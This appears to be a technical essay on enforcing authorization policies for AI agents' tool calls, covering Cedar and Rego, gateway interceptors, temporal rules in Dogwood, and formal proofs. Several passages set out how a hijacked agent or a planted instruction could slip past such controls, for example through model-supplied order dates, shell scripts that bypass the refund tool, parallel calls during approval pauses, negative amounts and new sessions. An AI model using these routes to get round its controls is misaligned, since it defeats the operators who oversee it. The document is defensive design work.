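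The lack of a complete analysis matters here because the agent writes the policy that restricts it. Liu and colleagues warn in their draft that a malicious agent could submit a policy that is less strict than it looks. When an agent exchanges its access for a narrower version, the server should check that the new policy permits nothing extra. Since that comparison is undecidable in general, the draft lets the server compare the lists of actions and locations that the agent declares. This can miss differences, since two policies can both declare `ProcessRefund` while only one limits the amount. The draft also warns that recursive Rego rules may never finish, although OPA rejects such rules.

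### Choosing a language

Cedar is the better choice for a limit that must hold whatever the model requests, such as the refund cap, particularly if many people edit the policies or outsiders supply them. Rego suits decisions with more than two outcomes and decisions that need computation over nested data, such as the value of an order or the contents of a cloud configuration. A company that already runs OPA with thorough tests may gain little from adding a second language for a few simple rules.

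The retailer could also run both engines and forward a call only if each allows it. The Rego policy could then only remove permissions, so any proven upper limit on what the Cedar policies allow would still hold for the combination. A proof that the Cedar policies always allow certain calls would not carry over, since a Rego rule might block a refund that Cedar permits.

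## Whether the policy engine sees every call and true facts

Every proof about the retailer's Cedar policies concerns authorization requests, but refunds result from tool calls. A $500 cap on requests also caps payments only if every refund goes through the engine first and the request describes the refund correctly. The policies can't ensure these conditions, which depend on the software that builds the requests and on what else the agent can reach.

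### Two ways to build the request

The policy feature of AWS's gateway, AgentCore, has been generally available since March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Strands Agents, a library for building agents, has a Cedar handler that does a similar job inside the agent's own program. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes how it builds a request, and the two compare as follows:

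| Part of the request | AgentCore gateway | Strands handler |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | User ID from a signed token, or the caller's AWS identity | The result of a function that the developer writes |
| Action | One for each tool | One for each tool |
| Resource | The gateway | A fixed placeholder, `Resource::"agent"` |
| Arguments | `context.input` | `context.input` |
| Other facts | Token claims as tags, and the current time | The UTC hour, a count of earlier calls, and fields the developer adds |
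| Schema | Always generated from the tools | Generated if the developer passes in the tool definitions |

The retailer's customers sign in with tokens, so its policies can check their tier. A caller who uses AWS credentials becomes an `IamEntity`, which has no tags. A policy can only match patterns in that caller's ID, so the retailer's Platinum rule can't work for such callers.

Mapping each tool to one action is coarse if a tool does several jobs. Suppose the retailer offers one tool, `manage_order`, with an argument that selects "refund", "cancel" or "reship". The engine receives the same action for all three, so a rule about refunds has to test the argument. Separate tools would make the rules simpler and harder to get wrong.

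AWS generates the Cedar schema from the tools' MCP descriptions, so whoever writes a tool's input schema also determines which arguments policies can mention. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* also documents one fact from outside the call, `context.system.now`, which holds the current time.

The Strands handler gets the principal from data that the application passes in with each run, such as a user ID, and relies on the application to have authenticated that user. If the developer's function finds no user, the handler denies every tool call. If the function crashes, the handler raises the error by default, but a developer can choose the `proceed` setting, which allows the call anyway and is unsuitable for an agent that pays out money.

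Cedar skips a policy that fails to evaluate. According to its documentation, Strands instead denies the call whenever the Cedar engine fails, including on evaluation errors. If this includes errors in single policies, an error in a `forbid` policy can't let a refund through.

However, the handler runs in the same process as the agent and reads its policies from files, so a tool that can write to those files could change the rules that apply after the next reload. Routing tool calls through a separate gateway prevents this, as long as the agent lacks the credentials to administer the gateway.

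A verified policy engine still depends on correct code around it. *Agenra* (2026) presents an authorization system for agents that runs its core decisions in Lean, and proves properties of that core. The guarantees assume that the Python code that translates and forwards each call is correct, and that the tools behave as described.

### Who controls each fact

The engine treats every value in a request as true, so the strength of a rule depends on who supplied the values it tests.

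| Source | Examples | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | User ID, customer tier, department | The user's record is mistaken or out of date |
| Application or gateway | Current time, deployment environment, order date from the database | A lookup fails or the code has a bug |
| Earlier tool result | Account number from a balance lookup | The tool returns text that an attacker wrote |
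| Model | Order number, refund amount, stated reason | The model makes an error or follows a planted instruction |

Token claims are the hardest for an agent to falsify because changing one would invalidate the signature. In an example from AWS, the identity service copies a user's department from their profile into the token, and AWS's agent platform then verifies the signature. A valid signature establishes that the identity service issued the claim, but the department could still be false if users could edit it in their own profiles.

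Tool results are a more reliable source of facts than the model but a less reliable one than the identity service. One of AWS's newer rules permits a transfer only if a balance lookup in the past hour returned the destination account. Under this rule, the model can't make a transfer to an account number it invented, but it can choose which accounts to look up beforehand.

A policy can rely on some arguments from the model more than others. The refund amount is an instruction, because the refund service pays whatever number the call contains, so the cap works even though an attacker may have influenced that number. An order date is a claim about something that has already happened, and the model can get it wrong.

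### The order date in a refund rule

AWS gives an example of a `forbid` rule that blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order. Its condition is:

```
context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now
```

The date is part of `context.input`, so the model writes it. Suppose a customer bought a coffee machine on January 10 and asks for a refund on June 1, claiming to have bought it on May 20. The model puts May 20 in the call. That is less than 90 days before the request, so the rule doesn't apply and the refund goes through. The team could have correctly proved that its policies never permit a refund whose `orderDate` is more than 90 days old, and the retailer would still have refunded an order from January.

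The model may also be able to leave the date out. If the tool's schema makes `orderDate` optional, the validator requires a `has` test, so the `forbid` doesn't apply when the date is missing. The team could instead put the 90-day condition in the `permit`, so that a call without a date matches no rule.

To remove the model's control over the date, the retailer has to get it from the order database. Cedar can't query a database, but AWS's gateway can run a request interceptor, a function that the customer writes and the gateway calls before the policy engine. According to AWS's *Types of interceptors*, the function can rewrite the body of the message. The retailer's interceptor would look up the order and overwrite the model's date:

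```
from the model:    { "orderId": "A-0417", "refundAmount": 450,
                     "orderDate": "2026-05-20" }
after the lookup:  { "orderId": "A-0417", "refundAmount": 450,
                     "orderDate": "2026-01-10" }
```

The 90 days now end on April 10, and the engine denies the refund. The gateway sends the rewritten message to the tool, so the engine and the refund service use the same order number. The model could still name a more recent order, but the service would then refund that order. To stop a customer from naming somebody else's order, the interceptor should also fetch the order's buyer, and the policy should compare the buyer with the principal.

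The text of the rule hasn't changed, but the guarantee is much stronger when the date comes from the database. The rule then blocks refunds that are late according to the retailer's records, rather than refunds that are late according to a date the model supplied.

This works only if the interceptor handles failed lookups safely. If it forwards the call unchanged when the database is down, the policy engine again uses the date the model supplied. AWS lets an interceptor answer the caller without contacting the tool, so it can return an error instead.

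A safe interceptor also needs a rule for missing data. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an article by AWS engineers, describes an insurer whose users in the EU may not open individual claim records. The interceptor looks up each user's region and adds it to the arguments, and a `forbid` applies when the region is "EU". If the interceptor has no region for a user, it writes "UNKNOWN", which none of the rules forbid. The list of users in the example code omits `adjuster002`, an EU user in the article's table of expected results, so the policy engine would allow a call that the table lists as denied.

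An example in Strands's documentation handles a similar case more safely. Its rule permits deployments only when the environment is "staging" or "dev". A missing environment becomes "unknown", which the rule doesn't permit, so the handler denies the call.

### Calls that never reach the engine

Complete mediation, one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, means that every relevant call passes through the gateway. This is hard to check. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel, the most privileged part of the system. The first version of the paper claimed that the system mediated all 123 paths from agents to it. A later test found that 43 of the 59 paths it listed went through the check, and the paper withdrew the claim. All tool calls were checked, but six paths through direct requests to the operating system were not.

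Ordinary deployments have simpler gaps. A developer may connect a tool directly to the agent's program to save time, and the gateway then never receives calls to it. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway also allows every request for MCP prompts and resources, the protocol's ways of offering text templates and data. If the retailer publishes its order records as MCP resources, the agent can read them regardless of the policies. A policy engine in log-only mode, which AWS recommends for trying out new rules, records its denials without enforcing them.

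General-purpose tools cause a harder problem. If the agent has a shell, the authorization request may contain only this:

```
action:   Action::"run_shell"
context:  { "input": { "command": "python cleanup.py" } }
```

The policy engine can compare the shell command with a pattern, but the request doesn't include the contents of `cleanup.py`, the script that the command runs. If the shell has network access and a credential for the refund service, the script can issue a $4,000 refund without calling ProcessRefund, even though the cap on ProcessRefund would still hold for every authorization request.

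*Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the level of tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor checks everything that enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment. It can apply file changes to a copy that only the agent sees, and it holds back messages to outsiders because sent messages can't be undone.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, which are a running program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. It can block a harmful step inside a permitted shell command and let the rest of the command continue, which gives finer control than a rule about `run_shell`. For requests that its initial profile doesn't cover, a language model judges whether the access is necessary and safe, but nobody can prove in advance which of these requests the model will allow. A company could use *AgentBouncer* with a gateway and keep the refund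 service's credential where the shell can't access it.

Approval steps have a similar gap. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, five of which can pause an action until a person approves it. In all five, another action from the same step went ahead during the pause. Suppose the model requests a refund and a replacement coffee machine together, and only the refund needs approval. The replacement can ship while the manager is still deciding, even though the run appears to have stopped. When Khan ran live models in unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On the more natural tasks of the τ-bench benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem appeared only when an injected instruction caused it.

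Khan's solution is a separate gate that every side effect has to pass through. Rules in the operating system's kernel force network traffic through the gate, even if a developer forgets to connect a tool to it. A malicious tool could still bypass the gate through shared files or memory.

The last common failure is a call that reaches the gateway with the wrong identity. Say the customer-service agent asks a shipping agent for help, and the shipping agent calls ProcessRefund with its own service account. The principal is now the shipping service, so the customer rule fails because the service didn't buy the order. The team might try to fix this by adding a `permit` for the service account, but that would let any customer's agent obtain refunds through that account.

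Passing the customer's original token along the chain preserves their identity, but every service then receives a token it could reuse elsewhere. The AWS engineers recommend exchanging the token at each step for a narrower one that works only for the next service and still names the customer. Millstone and colleagues say their own system can govern a later call in such a chain only if the platform attaches the identity of the agent that makes it.

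### Hiding tools from the agent

When an agent asks AWS's gateway for its tools, the gateway knows who is asking but not which arguments the model will choose. It therefore uses partial evaluation, as OPA can, and leaves the arguments unknown. For the bulk discount rule, the results are:

```
Gold customer:      false and (quantity >= 50)   →  always false
Platinum customer:  true  and (quantity >= 50)   →  quantity >= 50
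```

The gateway leaves ApplyBulkDiscount out of the Gold customer's tool list because no arguments could make the rule apply. It includes the tool in the Platinum customer's list because some call to it would succeed, but it still denies an order for ten items.

Shorter lists help the model choose the right tool and waste fewer calls. A model could still find an unlisted tool's name in a planted order note, or in a list that the client fetched before the policies changed, so AWS goes a little too far when it also argues that a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. A client can send a `tools/call` message with any name in it, so the gateway has to check each call separately, and AWS's gateway does.

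Redpanda's production system also puts policy limits into the tool descriptions. If a policy caps an argument, the agent receives an input schema with that maximum, so a model that follows the schema can stay within the limit on its first attempt. The boundary still enforces the limit on every call.

Designers must also choose how much to tell an agent when a call is denied. AWS's gateway can return an explanation that no policy applies to the request. Millstone and colleagues' system returns only an opaque failure, which gives an attacker less information but may leave an honest agent guessing why the call was denied.

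### Five obligations

Millstone and colleagues call their design Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. A component called a connector translates each tool call into a typed action, resource and fields. The boundary can permit, deny or hold the call, or narrow it before it reaches the backend (the system behind the tool). It can also remove records or fields from the response before the model receives them. Cedar makes the permit-or-forbid decisions, and annotations on the policies specify what to narrow or remove.

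Their guarantees depend on five obligations, which they spell out so that the theorems don't hide assumptions about the deployment:

- **Identity and coverage.** The platform attaches the agent's identity outside the arguments, where the model can't change it. Every call and response passes through the boundary, and the connector passes on every field that a policy may need.
- **Fixed inputs and default denial.** A call that matches no owner permit fails. A comparison between two sets of restrictions assumes the same schema, credential and outside facts for both.
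- **Correct filtering.** When a policy adds a condition to a query, the backend has to apply both the agent's condition and the policy's. Limits on the number of records apply after the backend responds, in case it ignores them.
- **Safe changes to writes.** The boundary may remove a field from an update only if the backend then leaves the stored value alone. If it may lower or raise a number, the schema has to declare which direction is more restrictive.
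- **Trusted facts and held calls.** Outside facts stay fixed during one decision. A held call has no effect until an authorized person approves it, and the approval covers only that exact call.

The third obligation is easy to break. Suppose the agent searches for orders that are "delivered or returned", and a policy adds "and bought by this customer". Pasted together without brackets, the query becomes:

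```
delivered or returned and bought by this customer
```

Most query languages apply "and" before "or", so the search returns everybody's delivered orders. In Millstone and colleagues' own benchmark, the simulated backend mishandled queries with joined filters in 116 trials, and in 65 of those it broadened a filter.

The fourth obligation matters for refunds too. If a call's `refundAmount` is too high, it would be safer for the boundary to deny the call than to remove the amount, because the refund service might refund the whole order if the amount is missing.

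### A ceiling that agent rules can only lower

In a single Cedar policy set, anyone who can add a `permit` may be able to widen access. Millstone and colleagues therefore split the policies into two tiers. The team responsible for the data writes the owner policy, which sets the maximum permissions for any agent. An agent's developers can write a policy for it, but that policy can only remove permissions.

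The boundary evaluates the tiers separately and keeps the stricter result at each stage. A denial is stricter than a hold, and a hold is stricter than a permit. For a search of the retailer's orders, the combination might look like this:

| | Owner policy | Agent policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Orders searched | All | This customer's | This customer's |
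| Maximum records | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Fields returned | Number, status, price | Number, status, address | Number, status |

The agent's builder asked for the address, but the owner policy doesn't grant it, so the agent never receives it.

Millstone and colleagues prove three results about this combination, given the five obligations. First, the order of the rules doesn't affect the outcome. Second, once the owner policy permits a call, adding a restriction never lets the agent do more. Third, whatever the agent policy is, the agent can do no more than the owner policy alone would allow. The proofs are short because each stage uses an operation, such as taking the smaller of two limits, for which these properties are easy to show. They are done with pen and paper, unlike Cedar's, and tests connect them to the released code.

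The second result doesn't cover adding a `permit` to the same tier, which can widen access as it can in ordinary Cedar. The third result depends on the owner policy being correct. If the data team sets the ceiling too high by mistake, the agent policies may not lower it enough.

### Schemas as part of the security boundary

All of this assumes that the schema and the connector's mapping describe the tools correctly. Suppose the refund service takes amounts in cents and the policy caps them at 50,000, which is $500. The service's developers then switch to whole dollars. The argument is still an integer with the same name, so the policy still validates and the proof of the cap still passes, but the agent can now refund $50,000.

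Millstone and colleagues conclude that companies should treat schemas as security-critical. A schema needs a named owner, and the company should release changes to it together with the policies. Someone also has to review the schema whenever a backend field or its meaning changes. If the schema omits an argument, no policy can restrict that argument, because policies can't refer to it.

Response schemas are a bigger gap, since most tools don't have one. MCP added them in mid-2025. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 popular open-source servers, and Millstone and colleagues report that only 234 of them, about 13%, declared an output schema. Without one, a gateway can't reliably tell which part of a response is the customer's address and which is the order's status, so it can't remove the address or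 use the status in a later decision. A company that wants these controls has to get the server's developers to declare a schema, or write one itself and keep it consistent with what the server returns.

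## Rules that depend on earlier calls

Even if every call passes through the gateway with accurate facts, the $500 cap doesn't limit how much the retailer's agent pays out in total. Ten refunds of $499 each satisfy the cap and total $4,990. Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so the tenth refund gets the same decision as the first.

The order of calls can matter too. Suppose the agent may read customers' confidential files to check delivery addresses, and may also send email. Each permission is reasonable alone, but a note planted in a customer's order could lead the agent to read a file and then email its contents to an attacker. To prevent this, the retailer needs a temporal policy, whose decisions depend on earlier calls as well as the current one.

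### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) establishes a limit on all such policies. Schneider considered a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break a rule. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, for which the monitor needs only two states:

```
no file read yet:   send → continue    read → switch to "file read"
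file read:          send → stop        read → continue
```

Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. The monitor has to decide from the steps so far, so it can enforce a rule only if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps and no later step can undo it. Any rule that meets this condition is a safety property by definition.

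"Every customer with a broken machine eventually gets a refund" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. However long the customer has waited, the refund could still come later, so the monitor can never detect a violation. A 24-hour deadline would make this a safety property, because a violation would then happen at a definite time. The monitor still couldn't prevent the violation, because it can't stop time from passing.

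AWS's gateway differs slightly from Schneider's monitor because it refuses a single call and lets the agent continue. Like the monitor, it can't make the agent issue a refund.

### Dogwood's events and operators

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds temporal conditions to Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and `forbid` still overrides `permit`. A temporal condition goes in a `when temporal` clause and can refer to the agent's earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event that the gateway records for each tool:

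| Event | When the gateway records it | What a rule can test |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | It authorizes a call | The call's arguments |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | The arguments and the tool's output |
| `error` | A policy denies the call or the tool fails | The arguments |

Dogwood's operators come from metric first-order temporal logic. A temporal logic has operators for "earlier" and "since", "metric" means that they can carry time limits, and "first-order" means that formulas can use variables for values such as amounts. Suppose the history contains events 1 to n at times t₁ to tₙ, where event n is the current request. The two basic operators then have these meanings:

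```
formerly within w P:   P holds at some event j ≤ n with tₙ − tⱼ ≤ w

P since within w Q:    Q holds at some event j ≤ n with tₙ − tⱼ ≤ w,
                       and P holds at every event after j, up to n
```

Both definitions include the current request, so a rule that searches for earlier refund requests will also match the one being evaluated. Dogwood can also count matching events or sum one of their fields. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* lists shorthand operators for these tasks, including one that counts distinct values. The project's roadmap includes liveness properties. A gateway could use them to report an overdue refund, but another component would have to pay it.

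### An approval and a budget

The retailer already has a `permit` for refunds under $500. It now wants a manager to approve each refund, and it wants refunds in one session to total at most $1,000 in 24 hours. It adds a tool, ApproveRefund, that asks a manager and returns the answer, and writes two rules:

```
// Approval rule
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
        resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway")
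unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"ApproveRefund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
    input.refundAmount: context.input.refundAmount,
    output.approved: true }
};

// Budget rule
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
        resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway")
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long). (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (i: Timepoint). where
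    (formerly within 24h (AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund"::request{
       eventResource: resource, input.refundAmount: dollars } && tp(i)))) == spent
  && spent > 1000
};
```

The approval rule checks for a manager's approval of the same order and amount. The model can't invent the approval, because `output.approved` comes from the tool. The budget rule adds up the refund requests, including the current one. The variable `i` is an event's position in the history, presumably so that two refunds of the same amount are both counted.

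With a plain `permit` for ApproveRefund, one morning's session might go like this:

| Time | Call | Approved in the past hour? | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | ApproveRefund, A-1182, $450: manager agrees | | | allow |
| 9:05 | ProcessRefund, A-1182, $450 | yes | $450 | allow |
| 9:10 | ProcessRefund, A-1201, $200 | no | $650 | deny |
| 9:12 | ApproveRefund, A-1201, $200: manager agrees | | | allow |
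| 9:15 | ProcessRefund, A-1201, $200 | yes | $650 | allow |
| 9:20 | ApproveRefund, A-1207, $400: manager agrees | | | allow |
| 9:25 | ProcessRefund, A-1207, $400 | yes | $1,050 | deny |

The gateway records the refund denied at 9:10 as an error, so it presumably doesn't count toward later totals. At 9:25 the manager has approved the refund, but it would exceed the budget.

The budget rule has a weakness if the retailer uses it without the approval rule. The existing `permit` allows negative amounts, so a hijacked agent could request a refund of minus $10,000. The refund service would probably reject the request, but the gateway would already have authorized it and added it to the history. The total would then be far below zero, and the agent could issue one $499 refund after another. The retailer can prevent this by requiring a positive amount in the `permit`.

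It also matters that both new rules are `forbid` rules. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives seven policies for a private bank's trading agent, all of them permits. According to the post, a trade goes ahead if all the policies permit it, but the engine allows a trade if any one of them does. One policy permits any trade under $25,000, so if the bank loads all seven, the agent can make dozens of $24,000 trades without a fresh market price, even though other policies require fresh prices and cap total trades at $60,000. The $60,000 cap policy also adds up price lookups instead of trades.

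### Three transfers at once

A model can request several tool calls in one step, so the gateway may have to decide on a second call before the first has finished. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of a $5,000 limit on transfers, with three requests for $2,000 arriving together. One version of the rule adds up responses, meaning completed transfers, and the other adds up requests. If the response version also adds the current amount, as it should, the results are:

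| Transfer | Completed transfers plus this one | Decision | Requests so far, including this one | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 + $2,000 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second | $0 + $2,000 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third | $0 + $2,000 | allow | $6,000 | deny |
| Paid out | | $6,000 | | $4,000 |

If the agent makes the transfers one after another, both versions deny the third, so a test that waits for each transfer to finish would miss the flaw. The request version has a smaller flaw in that it counts failed transfers toward the limit.

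The request version also works only if the engine decides one call at a time. Otherwise, two decisions could each miss the other's request. AWS allows only one authorization request at a time in each session. This limit doesn't help the response version, because the engine can decide on the second transfer while the first is still in progress.

Approvals have the same problem. Under the retailer's approval rule, the agent can use the manager's approval for order A-1182 again at 9:06 and refund the same coffee machine twice. AWS has a pattern for single-use approvals, which permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval:

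```
!transfer completed   since within 1h   approval completed
```

The pattern has to match completed transfers. If it matched requests, the current request would count as a transfer since the approval and would block itself. But two transfers requested together can then use the same approval, because neither has completed when the engine decides on the other. AWS advises clients to wait for each response before sending a call that depends on it, but a hijacked agent may not do so. The retailer could instead forbid a refund when the session contains more than one refund request for the same order. The first request goes through because it is the only one so far, and the second is blocked. However, a customer whose refund fails for a technical reason can't retry in that session until the first request leaves the rule's time window.

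Matching requests is also safer for the email rule. The gateway records a response shortly after the call completes, so an agent that reads a file and immediately sends an email might send it before the read appears in the history. The rule would also stop many harmless emails, since it checks only whether the agent has read a file, not whether the email contains anything from it.

### Keeping a history the rules can trust

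A temporal policy is only as reliable as its event log. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's developers expect anyone who runs it to provide, among other things, trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage, and separation between customers' histories. Tool names must also stay consistent. If the retailer renames `ProcessRefund` to `IssueRefund` and updates the budget rule to match, the rule no longer counts refunds logged under the old name. The log also contains sensitive data, so the retailer has to decide how long to keep it.

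Evaluation time can grow with the length of the log. For a simple budget, an engine could avoid rereading the log by storing a running total and subtracting refunds as they leave the 24-hour window. Rereading is harder to avoid for conditions that compare many events with each other. AWS says its open-source reference interpreter is for testing the language, not for production use.

In AWS's gateway, the history covers a single session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller chooses the session ID and sends it with each request, and requests without an ID fail if the engine has a temporal policy. The service combines the ID with the user's identity, so one customer can't add to another's history. But a caller can start a new session with an empty history at any time.

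When the history is empty, the retailer's approval rule denies every refund because it finds no approvals, but the budget rule starts again from zero, so the agent can pay out another $1,000. AWS warns that limits of this kind aren't a security control against callers who choose their own session IDs. The budget is stronger if the retailer's website sets the ID and the agent can't change it, although a customer may still get a new budget by opening a new chat.

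Adding or changing a temporal policy also ends the active sessions, because the recorded history no longer matches the rules. Requests that use an old session ID then fail, and the agent has to start a new session, so every such change resets the budget.

AWS documents several other limits:

- A temporal condition can look back at most 24 hours.
- An engine can have 25 temporal policies, each with up to three temporal operators.
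- The gateway and its targets must be in the same AWS account and Region.
- A count of approvals doesn't show whether they came from different people, so a rule can require two approvals but not two approvers.

Because of the 24-hour limit, temporal policies can't prevent every double refund. If the agent refunds an order on Monday morning and again on Tuesday afternoon, the first refund is too old for any rule to match, even within one session. The retailer still has to record refunds in its order database and have an interceptor add those records to the request. A monthly limit for each customer needs the same approach.

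### What happens to the proofs

Cedar's analysis tools don't work on temporal conditions, so a policy set that uses them can't get the proofs available for ordinary Cedar. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. A general analyzer for temporal conditions may be impossible. Full metric first-order temporal logic can express any formula of first-order logic about a finite set of events, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which limits the analysis of Rego, also applies to it. Dogwood uses only a subset of the logic, so the theorem alone doesn't show that analysis of Dogwood policies is undecidable.

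It is also unclear how much AWS checks when an operator adds a temporal policy. The example in AWS's authoring guide uses the strict setting FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS, but the guide doesn't specify which findings apply to temporal conditions. Misspelled fields and mismatched types are the easiest to check, since the gateway has a schema for events. Findings such as "always allows" would need an analysis that covers event histories.

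The retailer can recover some proofs because of how Dogwood works internally. Before Cedar makes a decision, the interpreter evaluates each temporal condition and puts the result in a field of the context. For analysis, the team can replace each condition with a field that may be true or false:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount > 0 && context.input.refundAmount < 500 };

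forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
unless { context.approved };

forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.overBudget };
```

This is ordinary Cedar, so the solver can analyze it. The solver considers all four combinations of the two fields. Every real history produces one of them, so anything the solver proves holds for every history, provided that the interpreter fills in the fields correctly. The team can still prove that every permitted refund is positive and below $500, and that the policies never allow a refund when `approved` is false. If a developer rewrites the ordinary conditions and leaves the temporal ones alone, the solver's "equivalent" result is also reliable.

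The solver has no information about what the two fields mean, so it can't prove the $1,000 budget itself. But once it has proved that permitted refunds are positive, a short argument by hand is enough to prove that the budget holds. Among the refunds that the engine allowed in one session during any 24-hour period, one came last. When the engine evaluated it, the total included all the others. No negative amounts offset them, and the total was at most $1,000, because otherwise the budget rule would have blocked the last refund. So the refunds in that period add up to at most $1,000.

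Some counterexamples from this method can't happen. Suppose the team extends the approval window from one hour to 24. The change can only allow more refunds, since an approval from the past hour is also an approval from the past 24. The analysis has a separate field for each window, however:

```
old version:  0 < amount < 500 and approved_1h
new version:  0 < amount < 500 and approved_24h
```

The solver can make `approved_1h` true and `approved_24h` false, which gives a refund that only the old version allows. It can also make `approved_1h` false and `approved_24h` true, which gives a refund that only the new version allows, so it reports the versions as incomparable. The team can correct this by adding a rule to both versions, for the analysis only, that forbids any request where `approved_1h` is true and `approved_24h` is false. Both versions then deny the impossible case, and the solver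 reports the new version as "more permissive".

Checks on whether the agent can ever use a tool are harder to repair. Suppose a refund requires an earlier delivery check, and another team writes a rule that a delivery check requires an earlier refund. The agent can never call either tool, but the solver sets both fields to true and reports that the policies allow both calls. It evaluates one request at a time, without checking whether a session could reach that state.

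### Other ways to analyze sequences

Some systems keep the history outside the policy language. The Strands handler puts a count of earlier calls into Cedar's context, and the solver can treat that count as an unknown number. A count preserves more information than a true-or-false field. For example, the solver can determine that a limit of five calls is stricter than a limit of ten. But the handler's code has to compute every fact about the past that a policy needs.

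NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, lists decidable policy comparison and a path to temporal policies among the reasons.

AWS has since announced Greenlight, a service that analyzes sequences of calls and became available in preview in December 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Greenlight uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules and paths to resources outside an agent's approved access, and can deploy the approved policies to AWS's agent gateway. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked.

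In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says that Greenlight's solver searches every order in which an agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. Greenlight's rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. The search could detect the two tools that each wait for the other, which the method with true-or-false fields misses. AWS's August statement about the loss of analysis may therefore already be out of date for some temporal rules, but it is unclear whether Greenlight can analyze any Dogwood policy or only the rules it helps draft.

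Dickson adds that some of Greenlight's checks end without a conclusion, as expected if the general problem is undecidable. The analysis also assumes that tools accurately report what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", a rule that requires verification before a refund will allow the refund, even though the proof about that rule is correct.

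## Whether a formal policy says what its authors meant

Suppose the retailer's staff handbook says "Limit customers' refunds to $500." The finance team means that no customer may receive more than $500 in a month. A developer reads the sentence as a limit on each refund and writes:

```
permit (principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
        resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway")
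when { context.input.refundAmount > 0 &&
       context.input.refundAmount <= 500 };
```

This policy passes every automatic check. It does no arithmetic, so it can't overflow. It allows some refunds and denies others, and no other rule duplicates or cancels it. The developer also writes a bounding policy that allows refunds of up to $500, and the solver proves that the refund policy stays within the bound. A customer who returns three coffee machines receives three refunds of $450, or $1,350 in total, without breaking the rule.

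The proof is correct, but it compares two formal statements that the developer based on the same misreading. A solver can't check a policy against a meaning that nobody has formalized. Language models now draft many policies from documents like this handbook, and they can misread a sentence too.

### From a handbook to a policy

Customers of AWS's gateway can describe a rule in English. According to AWS's documentation, the service interprets the description, generates candidate Cedar policies, validates them against the tools' schema, and applies automated reasoning to the result. In August 2026, AWS extended the service to Dogwood, its language for rules about earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes four steps:

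1. The service splits the document into single rules, since one sentence often contains several.
2. It sets aside the rules that the gateway can't enforce.
3. It translates the others into Dogwood, using the names of the agent's tools, arguments and outputs.
4. Dogwood's compiler checks that each policy parses and that every name in it exists. If a policy fails, the service translates the rule again with the error messages in view, for a limited number of rounds.

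The customer receives each policy next to the sentence it came from, along with a list of the rules that the service set aside.

The second step could prevent the retailer's mistake. One of AWS's examples of an unenforceable rule is a limit of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions, because the engine has access to only one session's history. Finance's monthly limit is unenforceable for the same reason. If the handbook states that limit in full, the service should set it aside, and the retailer can then enforce it through its order database. But if the handbook contains only "Limit customers' refunds to $500", the service could easily translate that into a cap on each call, and the later steps will accept it.

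AWS advises authors to name the customer or account a limit applies to, give an exact time window and threshold, and specify whether failed attempts count.

A generated policy can fail to match even a precisely worded rule. One of AWS's example rules lets an agent attempt no more than three refunds against the same account in an hour. The generated policy counts `request` events, and the post says that denied refunds count toward the limit. But according to AWS's documentation, the gateway records denied calls as `error` events instead. If the documentation is right, denied attempts don't count and the policy doesn't match the rule, but the compiler accepts it either way.

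Another example forbids transfers unless the agent has verified the caller's identity in the past 15 minutes. The service translated this into a `permit` for verified callers, although the post says limits become `forbid` rules. The translation works only while no other rule permits transfers. If a colleague later adds a rule permitting Platinum customers to transfer up to $1,000, those customers can do so without verification. A `forbid` with an exception for verified callers would still block them until they were verified.

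The stages of this process catch different errors:

| Stage | Errors it can catch | Errors it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules aside | Limits across sessions, or vague duties such as using good judgment | An ambiguous rule with one enforceable reading |
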